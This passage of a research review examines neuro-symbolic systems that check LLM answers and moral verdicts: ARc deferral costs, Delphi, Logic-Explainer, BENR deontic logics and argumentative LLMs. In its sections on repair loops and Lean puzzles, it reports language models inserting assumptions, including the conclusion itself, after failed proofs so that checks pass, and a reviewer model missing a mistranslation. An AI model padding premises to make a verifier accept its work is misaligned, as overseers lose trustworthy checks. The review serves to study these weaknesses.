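| Test set | GPT-5 alone | With ValidArgLLM | With sentence structure as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Medicine | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Everyday inference | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

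These apparently large gains are in F1, and a program that flags every item scores 0.67 when half of the items are faulty. GPT-5 alone scored below 0.67 on all three sets, which suggests a poorly chosen baseline, and the full system only matched 0.67 on everyday inference. Its medical score of 0.80 is a real improvement over flagging everything, but randomly inserted details are probably easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. Galitsky also puts the natural rate of such errors in the source material below 1%. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber real finds unless the system almost never flagged a correct item.

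A solver also needs reliable facts, so Farrugia and Dingli (2026), in *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims*, weigh evidence by its source. Their system translates a claim into first-order logic and looks for evidence in a collection of facts, each with a record of where it came from. It gives each fact a trust score from 0 to 1, by default the average of five marks: for a valid digital signature, the source's reputation, the fact's recency, the completeness of its record, and the number of independent sources that confirm it.

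The system compares the most trusted fact on each side of a claim. With the default settings, it verifies the claim if the best supporting fact scores above 0.5 and leads the best opposing fact by more than 0.3. It rejects the claim if the best opposing fact meets the same two conditions, and otherwise returns "indeterminate". For example, it rejected the claim that a common class of painkillers is safe for people with chronic kidney disease, because the best supporting fact came from an unsigned health blog and scored 0.24, while the best opposing fact came from the European Medicines Agency and scored 0.74. Because the system uses only the best fact on each side, nobody can get a claim verified by adding a hundred weak blogs, but ten good studies also count for no more than one.

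Farrugia and Dingli ran the system on 50 medical claims, with 98 facts to draw on. It verified 30 claims, rejected one and left 19 indeterminate. They haven't measured how many of these verdicts were correct, because experts haven't yet labelled the correct ones. The indeterminate claims included all 12 that applied, or ruled something out, only under a certain condition, such as the claim that patients with kidney failure should not receive drugs that harm the kidneys. Most norms have this conditional form, so on this evidence the system can confirm what kind of drug aspirin is but can't yet judge advice about who should take it.

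The run also skipped translation and used formulas that Farrugia and Dingli had written by hand. In a separate test, a small language model trained for the task translated the same 50 claims. Every formula was grammatical, but only 42% matched the handwritten one exactly. On a scale from 0 to 1, logical similarity averaged 0.80 overall and 0.48 for the six claims about drug interactions. A complete run would add these translation errors to any mistakes the trust scores allow.

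Some systems called verifiers contain no symbolic layer. The one in *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, 2025) checks whether a planned use of personal data complies with an article of Japan's privacy law. One copy of GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, analyses the law, another the business context and a third the risks, and a fourth decides. On 200 test cases, the system was 72% accurate, compared with 51% for a single copy, but took almost seven times as long.

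| Type of case (50 each) | One copy | Four copies |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly allowed | 16% | 90% |
| Clearly forbidden | 100% | 100% |
| Allowed because the person consented | 48% | 58% |
| Unclear | 40% | 40% |

Nearly all the gain came from clearly lawful cases, which the single copy had mostly rejected. Dividing the work did not improve results on the unclear ones. The third row is the strongest evidence for a symbolic layer. Nguyen and colleagues define an action as compliant if the person has given prior consent. Once the system has recorded that consent as a fact, a one-line rule would get every case of this type right, but the four copies got 42% of them wrong.

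Time limits are another condition that a fixed rule can enforce and a language model may overlook. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026), which turns regulations into executable code, describes a model that approved a company's handling of personal data because the company had published the details of its outsourcing. The model ignored the regulation's conditions about when the company had to publish them. A program that requires a date can't skip this check, although somebody still has to extract the right date from the file.

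### The price of deferring

An and colleagues argue that low recall is acceptable in regulated industries because it leads to more deferrals, not more failures. If a bank's chatbot wrongly tells people that they qualify for an interest-free loan, the harm grows with every conversation. If ARc declines to approve a correct answer, the company can revise the answer or pass the question to an employee.

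At the benchmark's rates, ARc would approve 106 out of 1,000 answers, 100 of them correct and 6 wrong, and defer the other 894. About 64% of the deferred answers would be correct, compared with 67% of all answers, so a deferral barely changes the chance that an answer is wrong. Employees would spend most of their time confirming correct answers, and might start to approve deferred answers without checking them.

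The value of ARc's approvals depends on what a company does now. A company that sends every answer unchecked would reduce its wrong answers from 330 to 6 per 1,000, but it would have to handle nine questions in ten some other way. A company whose employees review every answer would save 106 reviews per 1,000 and let 6 wrong answers through, or one for every 18 reviews saved. If the reviewers catch nearly all mistakes, this pays only if a wrong answer costs less than 18 reviews. The case for letting approved answers skip review is weaker where mistakes are more expensive, which is a problem for a product aimed at banks and hospitals. Vetted rules and a more accurate chatbot would both improve the ratio, but the published figures don't show by how much.

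*Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) reports results in a way that makes this trade-off easier to see. It gives three figures for every checker: the share of unsupported answers that it releases, the share of supported answers that it keeps, and the share of released answers that are unsupported. For a checker that releases nothing, the last figure is undefined rather than a perfect 0%. One checker was a medium-sized language model asked directly whether the source supported each answer. On 900 answers labelled by people, it released 13.6% of the unsupported ones and kept 66.9% of the supported ones, and 9.3% of the answers it released were unsupported. ARc's figures in its own, different test were 1.8%, 14.9% and 5.6%. A company able to review most answers might prefer ARc; otherwise it would probably choose the language model.

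Deferring takes the least work when the verdict shows what is missing. An employee who receives an "ambiguous" answer has to start almost from the beginning. A "satisfiable" verdict comes with two scenarios that differ in some condition, so the chatbot itself can often ask the customer about that condition. In the park visitor's case, it would only have to ask whether she is willing to buy 15 credits.

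## Testing and repairing moral judgements

A checker can compare an answer about refunds with the refund policy, but moral questions rarely come with such a document, so moral verdicts need other tests. Researchers can ask whether people agree with a verdict, or check whether it is consistent with the system's other verdicts. They can also make the system give its reasons, use a solver to determine whether the verdict follows from them, and send the reasons back for repair if it doesn't.

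### Verdicts without reasons

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a model designed to judge almost any everyday situation as people would. It was trained on 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers and responds to a short description with a short verdict. For example, it called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On examples held back from training, it agreed with the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3.

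That comparison favours Delphi, which had trained on examples of the same kind. GPT-3 reached 82.8% when its prompt included such examples. Agreement with human verdicts is also a limited measure of moral competence. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, and they warn that matching human verdicts on carefully chosen cases may not test the reasoning that real use requires.

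The public demo attracted over four million queries, and users soon found inconsistent verdicts. According to the magazine Nautilus, Delphi called "becoming a robot" bad and "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. It also misjudged "mass genocide for greater good". The researchers labelled the demo more clearly as research and updated the software to block racist and sexist verdicts.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, looked for principles behind Delphi's verdicts by giving it standard ethics questionnaires. Delphi agreed with every scenario that treats all people's welfare as equally important and with none that harms someone for the greater good. Its answer to the genocide query conflicts with this pattern, though the two results may come from different versions of the demo. Delphi also agreed with every statement in one set, however Fraser and colleagues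 rephrased them, so they had to use mild denials such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history" to find any differences.

A larger test combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups. Delphi rejected 1.3% of the resulting statements when they took the form "poor people have the right to own property", and 0.2% when they said "should have". Some of that difference may be reasonable, because the first form can be read as describing the world as it is. Delphi gives no reasons, so nobody can tell which reading a verdict reflects.

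### Ten moral rules and a vote

The journal version, published four years later as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds a system called Delphi-Hybrid. It collects many related verdicts instead of relying on one, and looks for the most coherent set.

Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the system splits the phrase into "shooting a bear" and "save your child", and GPT-3 writes paraphrases such as "defending your child by shooting a bear". Delphi judges each of these as positive, neutral or negative. Another language model, COMET, lists likely motives, preconditions and effects. Fixed code searches that list for words connected with ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", and derives further judgements from them. For example, if words about protecting life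 outweigh words about killing, the rule against killing may return "neutral".

All these judgements become nodes in a graph, and an edge joins any two that conflict logically. A solver then decides which to keep by maximising a total:

```
total = Σ wᵢ·xᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ      with xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ
```

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps judgement i and 0 if not. The second sum covers the conflicting pairs, and each pair adds 1 unless the system keeps both members. Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation and its paraphrases have a weight w of 3, while Delphi's verdicts on the parts and the judgements from Gert's rules have a weight of 1. The final verdict is the majority among the judgements the system keeps.

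Suppose Delphi approves of "mass genocide for greater good" but disapproves of two paraphrases and of "mass genocide" alone, and the rule against killing also gives a negative judgement. If the approval conflicts with all four, the main options are:

| Option | Weight kept | Conflicts resolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all five | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Drop the approval | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Drop the four disapprovals | 3 | 4 | 7 |

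The system drops the approval and returns "negative". A plain majority vote would have given the same result here, but the calculation also identifies the verdict that didn't fit.

Under these weights, dropping a verdict on the whole situation loses three points and gains one for each conflict it resolves, so it raises the score only if that verdict conflicts with at least four of the judgements that stay. "Do not kill" alone can therefore never remove Delphi's approval of a killing. Gert's rules only count towards removing a verdict, whereas the norms in Benzmüller and Lomfeld's governor could stop an action.

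Delphi-Hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on a set of morally charged queries from the demo and 2.0% lower on ordinary examples. The researchers chose the first set partly because Delphi found it difficult, which gives an advantage to almost any system that departs from Delphi's verdicts. Another remedy, further training on 78,131 corrected queries, used no symbolic rules and reduced the errors about human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%.

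Jiang and colleagues also say the graph makes the system more interpretable, but they support this with an example rather than a test with readers. The graph faithfully shows how the system combined its judgements, and a user can change a rule and run the system again. But most of the weight usually comes from Delphi's own verdicts, which the graph doesn't explain.

### Proving that a norm was violated

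Logic-Explainer is a system that requires a verdict to follow from the reasons given for it. In *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) gave it short statements of morally unacceptable acts, such as "I crushed the frog". It had to identify which of six norms each act violated (care, fairness, authority, sanctity, loyalty or liberty) and explain why, but it didn't have to decide whether the act was wrong.

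The language model was GPT-3.5-turbo and the solver was NLProlog, which works backwards from a goal to the facts that would establish it. The procedure is a loop:

1. A separate program identifies who did what to whom.
2. The language model writes some explanatory facts and proposes a violated norm.
3. It translates the facts into rules, which join a fixed set of rules about what violates each norm.
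4. The solver tries to prove each possible violation and returns the one with the highest-scoring proof.
5. If this matches the model's proposal, the explanation counts as valid. The system removes any facts that the proof didn't use and stops.
6. Otherwise, the system keeps only the facts that appeared in a proof and asks the language model for missing facts that would make its proposal follow. The model then chooses a norm again in light of the longer explanation, and the loop returns to step 3.

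For the frog, the rules include these, where ":-" means "if":

```
violate_care(X, Y)  :-  physical_harm(X), animal(Y)     fixed rule
compression(X)      :-  crush(X)                        from the model
pushing_force(X)    :-  compression(X)                  from the model
animal(X)           :-  frog(X)                         from the model
```

To prove a violation of care, the solver needs physical harm and an animal. The frog is an animal, but no rule mentions physical harm, so an ordinary solver would fail. NLProlog can instead match two names if their meanings are similar enough. "Pushing force" scores 0.82 against "physical harm", above the threshold of 0.5, so the proof succeeds.

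This tolerance helps when a model uses different words for the same thing, but it weakens the guarantee that a proof normally gives. The same match would classify pushing a sheep through a gate as physical harm. In another published proof, about someone who lifts their parents' credit cards, the solver matches "their credit cards" to "lifting a credit card without permission" because the phrases are similar. That match adds the lack of permission, which is what makes the act wrong.

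Quan and colleagues tested the system on 166 easier and 145 harder statements from ETHICS, a collection of everyday moral scenarios. Three annotators had labelled the violated norms. The baselines were GPT-3.5 answering directly and GPT-3.5 with a chain of thought.

| Method | Valid explanations, easy | Valid explanations, hard | F1 for the norm, easy | F1 for the norm, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
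| Direct answer | – | – | 40.1 | 55.0 |
| Chain of thought | 22.9% | 10.3% | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Logic-Explainer, no revision | 40.4% | 31.7% | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| Logic-Explainer, three revisions | 65.1% | 55.2% | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| People | – | – | 85.1 | 83.4 |

The explanations also became much tidier. Among the valid ones for the easier statements, the share with unnecessary facts fell from 86.6% to 4.6%.

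Revision improved validity much more than correctness, however. An explanation counts as valid when the model's proposal and the solver's proof agree, whether or not they agree with the annotators. On the harder statements, three rounds of revision raised validity by 23.5 percentage points and the F1 for naming the right norm by 0.3 points. On the easier ones, the gains were 24.7 and 4.8 points. The loop was very good at making the proposal and the proof agree, but it rarely corrected a wrong proposal.

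In one published example of a revision, the model proposes that the statement "I left from the prison without checking out" describes a violation of authority. Its first explanation is that a prison is an institution of authority and that checking out keeps everyone safe. The solver can't prove a violation from this, because under the fixed rules a violation of authority requires disobedience or disrespect. The model then generates seven premises, including that leaving a prison without permission can be a form of disobedience towards those who run it. The proof now succeeds, and a further round reduces the premises to three.

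From the statement alone, the speaker could be a prisoner or a visitor who forgot to sign out. One of the surviving premises calls the act a challenge to "the legitimacy of the justice system", but few people would say that of a visitor who broke a rule out of carelessness. The added premises determined the moral character of the act, and the solver had no way to check them.

When Quan and colleagues later built a collection of explanations, they supplied the correct norm from the start. The loop reached a proof for 247 of the 311 statements within four rounds. It would be useful to know how often the loop would have succeeded with a wrong norm.

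### The same loop in four logics

A successor called Faithful-Refiner replaced word matching with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs strictly. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, tested it on general and scientific reasoning, not moral cases. The system breaks a proof into steps, finds the first step that fails, and prompts the language model to repair the explanation there. It also checks that the premises don't contradict each other.

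With DeepSeek-V3, the share of valid explanations rose from 41% to 95% on the easiest of three sets of 100 problems and from 7% to 73% on the hardest, within ten rounds. In the hardest set, nine out of ten of the explanations that ended up valid had needed repair. Repair is fairly harmless when the missing premise is that people in a park are outdoors, but in a moral argument the missing premise may be what people disagree about.

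Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, applied this loop to moral questions again and varied the logic it uses. They wrote 103 cases, called BENR (Bioethical Explanations and Normative Reasoning). Of these, 47 concern bioethics, including 13 about euthanasia. The others cover classical logic (5 cases), common sense (10), default assumptions (17), and relations between notions such as obligation and permission (24). Each case consists of premises, a conclusion, and an explanation meant to connect them.

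The system uses a language model to translate the case into formulas. Isabelle/HOL checks that these are well formed and don't contradict each other, then tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the language model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

The four logics were first-order logic, KD, and two logics of conditional obligation. One of these, DDLE, ranks situations from best to worst. The other, DDL_CJ, is Carmo and Jones's logic, which separates actual from ideal obligations. In each table cell, the first figure is for GPT-4o and the second is for an early DeepSeek model.

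| Logic | Proved, all 103 cases | Proved, bioethics | Proved, common sense | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 40% / 43% | 13% / 15% | 80% / 90% | 2.9% / 3.9% |
| KD | 78% / 77% | 77% / 68% | 50% / 70% | 1.9% / 7.8% |
| DDLE | 51% / 60% | 38% / 53% | 60% / 70% | 12.6% / 16.5% |
| DDL_CJ | 75% / 61% | 83% / 66% | 50% / 40% | 5.8% / 19.4% |

GPT-4o with KD had the best overall result, completing proofs in 80 of the 103 cases (77.67%). First-order logic did best on common sense, but that category had only ten cases, and its lead over the next best logic was two cases for each model. The richer logics had more syntax errors, presumably because their notation is less common in the models' training data.

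Farjami and colleagues attribute KD's success to its built-in principle that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. In first-order logic, this principle has to be added as a premise, and the model may leave it out.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the translations also differed in how detailed they were. The first-order version splits every event into an action, an agent and whatever the action affects, and all of these must match from one sentence to the next. The instructions for KD call for a single letter for each whole action, reused wherever that action appears. In any logic, such coarse formulas give a proof fewer places to fail. A fairer comparison would use equally coarse formulas for first-order logic.

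KD's lead also doesn't mean it is safe to use for norms in general. KD derives a contradiction from Chisholm's example of an ordinary broken promise, and none of BENR's groups is devoted to duties that arise from breaking other duties.

The success rate measures how often the loop proved a conclusion that the researchers had supplied, not how often the moral judgements were correct. A system that could prove anything while passing the check for contradictions would score 100%.

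### The feverish patient

In one BENR case, a patient severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The other premises are that you should respect other people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The task is to prove that you ought to give the treatment.

In the explanation supplied with the case, respect for autonomy would normally make the patient's refusal a reason not to treat, while the benefit is a reason to treat. But the patient wasn't mentally competent, so the refusal doesn't express an autonomous decision. The reason against treatment therefore no longer applies, which leaves the reason to treat.

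Most readers will follow this argument easily, but Isabelle/HOL couldn't complete the proof. None of the four logics has a symbol for "is a reason for", so each translation had to express it some other way. The first-order translation used a predicate, and the KD translation used an unanalysed letter. The DDLE translation began with conditional obligations but switched to a letter during revision. None of these versions connects having a reason to treat with being obliged to treat.

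With GPT-4o, the first round of repairs produced a different new sentence in each logic:

| Logic | Sentence added or rewritten, in brief |
|---|---|
| First-order | The refusal is a reason not to treat *unless* the patient lacks competence |
| DDLE | A refusal that isn't autonomous is not a valid reason against treatment |
| KD | If the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against is undercut, you ought to treat |
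| DDL_CJ | If the refusal isn't autonomous, the duty to give life-saving treatment takes precedence |

Only DDL_CJ led to a complete proof. It expressed both reasons as conditional obligations and turned the new sentence into a third. In the notation O(B/A), meaning that B is obligatory given A, a simplified version reads:

```
1.  O(¬treat / refusal)           reason against
2.  O(treat / benefit)            reason for
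3.  ¬autonomous                   from the fever
4.  O(treat / ¬autonomous)        added in the repair
5.  O treat                       from 3 and 4
```

In this version, the conclusion doesn't depend on lines 1 and 2. It would still follow from the fever and the new rule if both reasons were deleted, along with the principles of autonomy and wellbeing. The explanation was originally an argument about how two reasons interact, but it now relies on a rule that prescribes the verdict for patients like this one.

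The repair also changed the moral claim. In the original explanation, the fever *undercuts* the refusal, so that it no longer counts. "Takes precedence" suggests that the refusal still counts but is outweighed. The difference would matter for a treatment with a small benefit, because a refusal that still counts might be strong enough to prevail.

An argumentation framework would express the original reasoning more directly. The argument from the refusal and the argument from the benefit attack each other, and the argument from the fever attacks the argument from the refusal. Removing the argument from the refusal is enough for the argument from the benefit to stand, without a rule about precedence, as with the ambulance crew's arrival in Anna's case. Farjami and colleagues acknowledge that undercutting is typical of defeasible logic and argumentation, and that DDL_CJ wasn't designed for it.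 They didn't test an argumentation system.

### What a completed proof is worth

Unless something restricts the premises that a repair loop may add, a completed proof is no evidence for its conclusion over the opposite. Let P be the premises of a case and C the conclusion. If C doesn't follow from P, the loop can always add the premise "if P, then C", and then it does. The new premise passes the check for contradictions as long as P and C are compatible. When P leaves a moral question open, P is also compatible with the opposite of C, so the loop could just as well add "if P, then not C" and prove the opposite.

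The best evidence on whether models exploit this comes from Kim and colleagues, whose study of Lean proofs tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles. In one experiment, they gave the models each puzzle twice, asking them once to prove the conclusion true and once to prove it false. A faithful translation can't allow both proofs. On 203 puzzles from one collection, once the researchers had set aside those with faulty premises or labels, the models proved between 0 and 4 both ways, depending on the model and the instructions. On 100 puzzles from another, the figure was 3 to 11, partly because of quirks in the questions. When the models couldn't prove what they had been told to, they usually reported failure.

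That is reassuring about the models, but less so about repair loops. GPT-5 did add assumptions when Kim and colleagues separated translation from proof. Most were the conclusion itself, though some were common knowledge that the puzzle had left out. On puzzles where GPT-5 added assumptions in only some runs, those runs took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the others. This suggests that the additions tended to follow failed proofs. A repair loop deliberately creates the same situation, since it responds to a failed proof by prompting the model for another premise. In Logic-Explainer, the model's assigned task is to add premises, which was against the rules in the puzzles.

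Adding premises can be legitimate, since people leave most of their premises unstated. When human evaluators examined a sample of Logic-Explainer's failed explanations, they found that about 82% lacked only a plausible premise. The test is whether someone undecided about the conclusion could accept the new premise on other grounds. "People in a park are outdoors" easily meets this test, as does "a patient severely confused by fever isn't competent to refuse treatment", which a doctor can assess without deciding what to do next. "If the refusal isn't autonomous, treatment takes precedence" is much closer to the conclusion. Many people would accept this premise, and the verdict may well be right, but the proof gives them no new reason to accept the verdict.

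Defenders of these systems can reply that the disputed step is at least out in the open. Delphi might well have approved of treating the patient, and a critic would have had nothing to argue with. Line 4 gives the critic a definite target. Suppose that last week, when fully competent, the patient had signed a refusal of this very treatment. The rule still requires treatment, since it mentions only the present refusal. A doctor who thinks that wrong can add a condition:

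```
4a.  O(treat / ¬autonomous ∧ ¬earlierRefusal)
```

Now the proof of the obligation to treat fails if the facts record an earlier refusal and succeeds if they record that there was none.

This advantage depends on people noticing the step. Logic-Explainer's second explanation of the prison case contains seven premises in similar language, and nothing in the text marks the one that made the proof work. Removing unused premises shortens the list but may also remove considerations that a critic would want to see weighed. In the patient's case, it could leave only a rule, with no mention of autonomy as a principle. A display that keeps the original reasons and marks every addition would serve reviewers better.

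The choice of logic also affects which part of an argument the repair brings to light. With first-order logic and DDLE, the repair addressed whether a confused refusal counts as a reason, while with KD and DDL_CJ it addressed the final step from reasons to obligation. A hospital that used only one of these logics would be alerted to only part of the argument. The published repairs also can't explain why a model favours a verdict, because in BENR the researchers chose the conclusion before the model wrote anything.

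A second language model could look for suspicious additions, but this check is unreliable. In one of Kim and colleagues' puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the translation and missed the error, even though this reading appeared in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

The most obvious gap in the evidence is the lack of human judgements of repaired moral explanations. The evaluation of Logic-Explainer classified the failures but didn't assess whether the successful explanations were acceptable. Farjami and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't examined whether their repairs are the ones people would find most natural. Both studies also used models that are now old. Newer models would probably make fewer syntax errors and complete more proofs, but they may also be better at finding premises that close gaps in an argument for either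 side of a moral question.

Kim and colleagues' two-way test could be adapted to measure this. A researcher would run the loop twice on each moral case, once for the verdict and once for its opposite, and show people both sets of additions without revealing which verdict the dataset gives. For the feverish patient, one run might add that treatment takes precedence over a refusal that isn't autonomous. The other might add that nobody may treat a refusing patient until the fever has come down and someone has asked again. If both proofs succeed, they give no reason to prefer either verdict, and the choice depends on which addition doctors, patients or ethicists find easier to accept.

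## Computing a verdict from arguments for and against

Argumentative language models, or ArgLLMs, can represent one reason as slightly better than another, whereas a proof only succeeds or fails. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a numerical score, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a verdict. Researchers have mostly tested this on factual claims, because they can check the verdicts against known answers.

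### From two arguments to one number

One claim that Freedman and colleagues gave to their system is "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain". The system handles it in three steps:

1. The language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. The prompt lets it return "N/A" if it has no convincing argument for a side.
2. In a separate request, the model rates each argument from 0% to 100%. The rating covers both whether the argument is true and how well it supports or refutes the claim.
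3. The formula computes the claim's strength. The system returns "true" if the strength is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

For a longer debate, the model also writes one argument for and one against each of the first two. Researchers call the short version depth 1 and the longer one depth 2.

The arguments and their scores form a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), which consists of a set of arguments (including the claim itself), a set of attacks, a set of supports, and a base score from 0 to 1 for every argument. The base score is an argument's strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. One argument can't both attack and support another. A gradual semantics is a fixed formula that computes a final strength for every argument from these four parts, whereas the labellings used for the airline dispute could only mark an argument "in", "out" or "undecided".

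Most ArgLLMs use a gradual semantics from 2016 called DF-QuAD. For an argument with base score b, it works like this:

```
F()            = 0
F(v1, ..., vn) = 1 − (1 − v1) × ... × (1 − vn)

A = F(final strengths of the attackers)
S = F(final strengths of the supporters)

strength = b − b × (A − S)           if A ≥ S
strength = b + (1 − b) × (S − A)     if S > A
```

F combines the arguments on one side into a single force. If the supporters are stronger, the argument's score rises from its base score towards 1, and if the attackers are stronger, it falls towards 0. The gap between the two forces determines how much of the remaining distance the score covers.

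For the claim about Kepler, the supporter scored 0.85 and the attacker 0.70. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, the gap of 0.15 moves it 15% of the way from 0.5 to 1:

```
strength = 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575
```

The verdict is "true", but only narrowly. Freedman and colleagues show a strength of 0.75 in their illustration, but to reach that the claim would need a base score of about 0.71 rather than a neutral one.

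With more layers, the program starts at the outermost arguments and works inwards. Suppose the attacking argument is that no precise records are available, and a reply scoring 0.6 is that the censors' lists survive. The reply reduces the attacker's score from 0.70 to 0.28, which raises the claim's score to 0.785. In Anna's case, the new argument about the ambulance crew also helped an old one by weakening its attacker, but here the effect comes in degrees.

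### Many weak arguments against one strong one

Suppose a claim has three supporting arguments, each with a strength of 0.5, and one attacking argument with a strength of 0.8. The supporting arguments have a combined strength of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875, so together they outweigh the stronger attacking argument, and the claim's final score is 0.5375.

Not every formula weighs numbers in the same way. Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *ArgRAG*, use one called quadratic energy, which adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers'. If the result E is positive, the claim moves towards 1 by E²/(1 + E²) of the remaining distance, and if E is negative, it moves towards 0 by the same rule. For a claim that starts at 0.5, the two formulas give:

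| Arguments | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| One supporter at 0.85, one attacker at 0.70 | 0.575 | 0.511 |
| Three supporters at 0.5, one attacker at 0.8 | 0.538 | 0.664 |
| One supporter at 0.5, one attacker at 0.8 | 0.350 | 0.459 |
| One supporter at 0.9, two attackers at 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.495 |

In the last row, the formulas give different verdicts. Quadratic energy gives the two attackers a combined strength of 1.0, which exceeds 0.9, while DF-QuAD gives them 0.75.

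Whether several weak arguments should outweigh one strong one depends on how the arguments are related. DF-QuAD's F is also the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. Suppose you want to know whether a restaurant opens on Mondays. Its website lists Monday hours, a friend thinks she ate there on a Monday, and a neighbour remembers seeing the lights on. If each reason independently has an even chance of being sound, and any one sound reason would settle the matter, then the chance that at least one is sound is 87.5%.

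The arguments are not independent if the friend and the neighbour both got their information from the website. Then there is only one reason, and the third row of the table applies. The verdict on the same evidence changes from "true" to "false" because somebody noticed that two arguments repeated the first. Many weak arguments can also outweigh a strong one. Sixteen supporters at 0.1 have a combined force of 0.81, enough to beat an attacker at 0.8, so anyone who can add arguments freely can win by adding enough weak ones.

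Other questions can be settled by a single argument. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, however many white ones people have seen. But if the black swan is an attacker with a score of 1 and there are three supporters at 0.9, DF-QuAD leaves a neutral claim at 0.4995, and a claim that started at 0.6 would come out true. Norms often work the same way as the swan example. A competent patient's refusal of treatment still holds when the doctor can list four benefits, and a system that puts refusal and benefits on the same scale can get this wrong. Defeasible rules avoid the problem because a stated priority doesn't depend on how many rules are on each side.

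Freedman and colleagues' original design limits padding by allowing at most one supporter and one attacker per argument. But under this limit, the formula adds very little. At depth 1 with a neutral claim, the verdict is "true" if the supporter scored higher than the attacker.

### What the first experiment found

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models, all now old, including Mixtral, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. They rewrote questions from three existing collections as claims. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim has claims that take several steps of reasoning to judge, and MedClaim comes from medical licensing exams. Each set had 500 claims, half of them true, so guessing would score 50%.

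They compared the ArgLLMs with three simpler methods: asking whether the claim is true, asking for a confidence from 0 to 100, and using a chain of thought. The ArgLLMs gave the claim either a neutral base score or the model's own estimate. Averaging the published accuracies over the seven models gives:

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.4% | 66.4% | 60.4% |
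| Confidence in the claim | 72.4% | 65.4% | 59.1% |
| Chain of thought | 74.3% | 67.7% | 62.3% |
| ArgLLM, neutral claim, depth 1 | 66.6% | 59.6% | 55.1% |
| ArgLLM, neutral claim, depth 2 | 67.4% | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| ArgLLM, estimated claim, depth 1 | 73.6% | 66.1% | 58.1% |
| ArgLLM, estimated claim, depth 2 | 72.9% | 65.3% | 58.0% |

The best ArgLLM scored close to chain of thought on the first two tests and about four points behind it on the medical one. In an extra run on MedClaim with the larger GPT-4o, the best ArgLLM reached 83%, compared with 85% for both direct questioning and chain of thought.

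The comparison with the second row is more revealing. An ArgLLM with an estimated claim score starts from almost the same number as the confidence method and then adjusts it using the arguments. Over all 21 combinations of model and test, the adjustment at depth 1 raised accuracy by a negligible 0.3 percentage points on average. When the claim started at a neutral 0.5, so that the verdict depended only on the arguments, accuracy was about six points lower than with an estimated score.

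The formula helps to explain this. If the model rates a claim at 0.8, the attackers' combined force must exceed the supporters' by at least 0.375 to overturn it. When the arguments are fairly evenly matched, the verdict simply follows the model's initial rating, for which the graph contains no reason. The arguments therefore explain the least in the most accurate version, which affects how far people can understand and correct such a system.

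### Where the scores come from

Everything depends on the base scores, and asking a model to rate its own arguments may seem a crude way to get them. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared it with three more elaborate methods. In each, the model writes ten versions of an argument, and the score depends on how well they agree:

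- Semantic entropy groups the versions that mean the same thing and measures how widely they spread over the groups.
- LUQ uses a second model to judge whether the versions imply or contradict one another, and computes the score from these judgements.
- Eccentricity turns similar judgements into a graph and measures how far the versions lie from its centre.

Three models, three tests and four types of ArgLLM made 36 configurations. Semantic entropy needs the model's internal probabilities, which were unavailable for GPT-4o mini, so it was used in only 24 of them.

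| Method | Configurations | Best | Not significantly worse than the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a rating | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| LUQ | 36 | 10 | 13 |
| Semantic entropy | 24 | 1 | 15 |
| Eccentricity | 36 | 1 | 8 |

Asking for a rating, the simplest method, tied with LUQ once and was never significantly worse than the best method. Its largest lead over the runner-up was 14.6 percentage points, and it never trailed by more than 2.8. It also takes much less computation, since the others need ten versions of every argument and, in this implementation, a second model to compare them.

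Zhou and colleagues suggest that agreement is harder to measure between long, contentious passages than between short facts. A more basic problem is that agreement doesn't show that an argument is good. A model that has learned a popular myth may write the same bad argument ten times, and all three methods would give it a high score. Asking for a rating at least directs the model to assess whether the argument is true.

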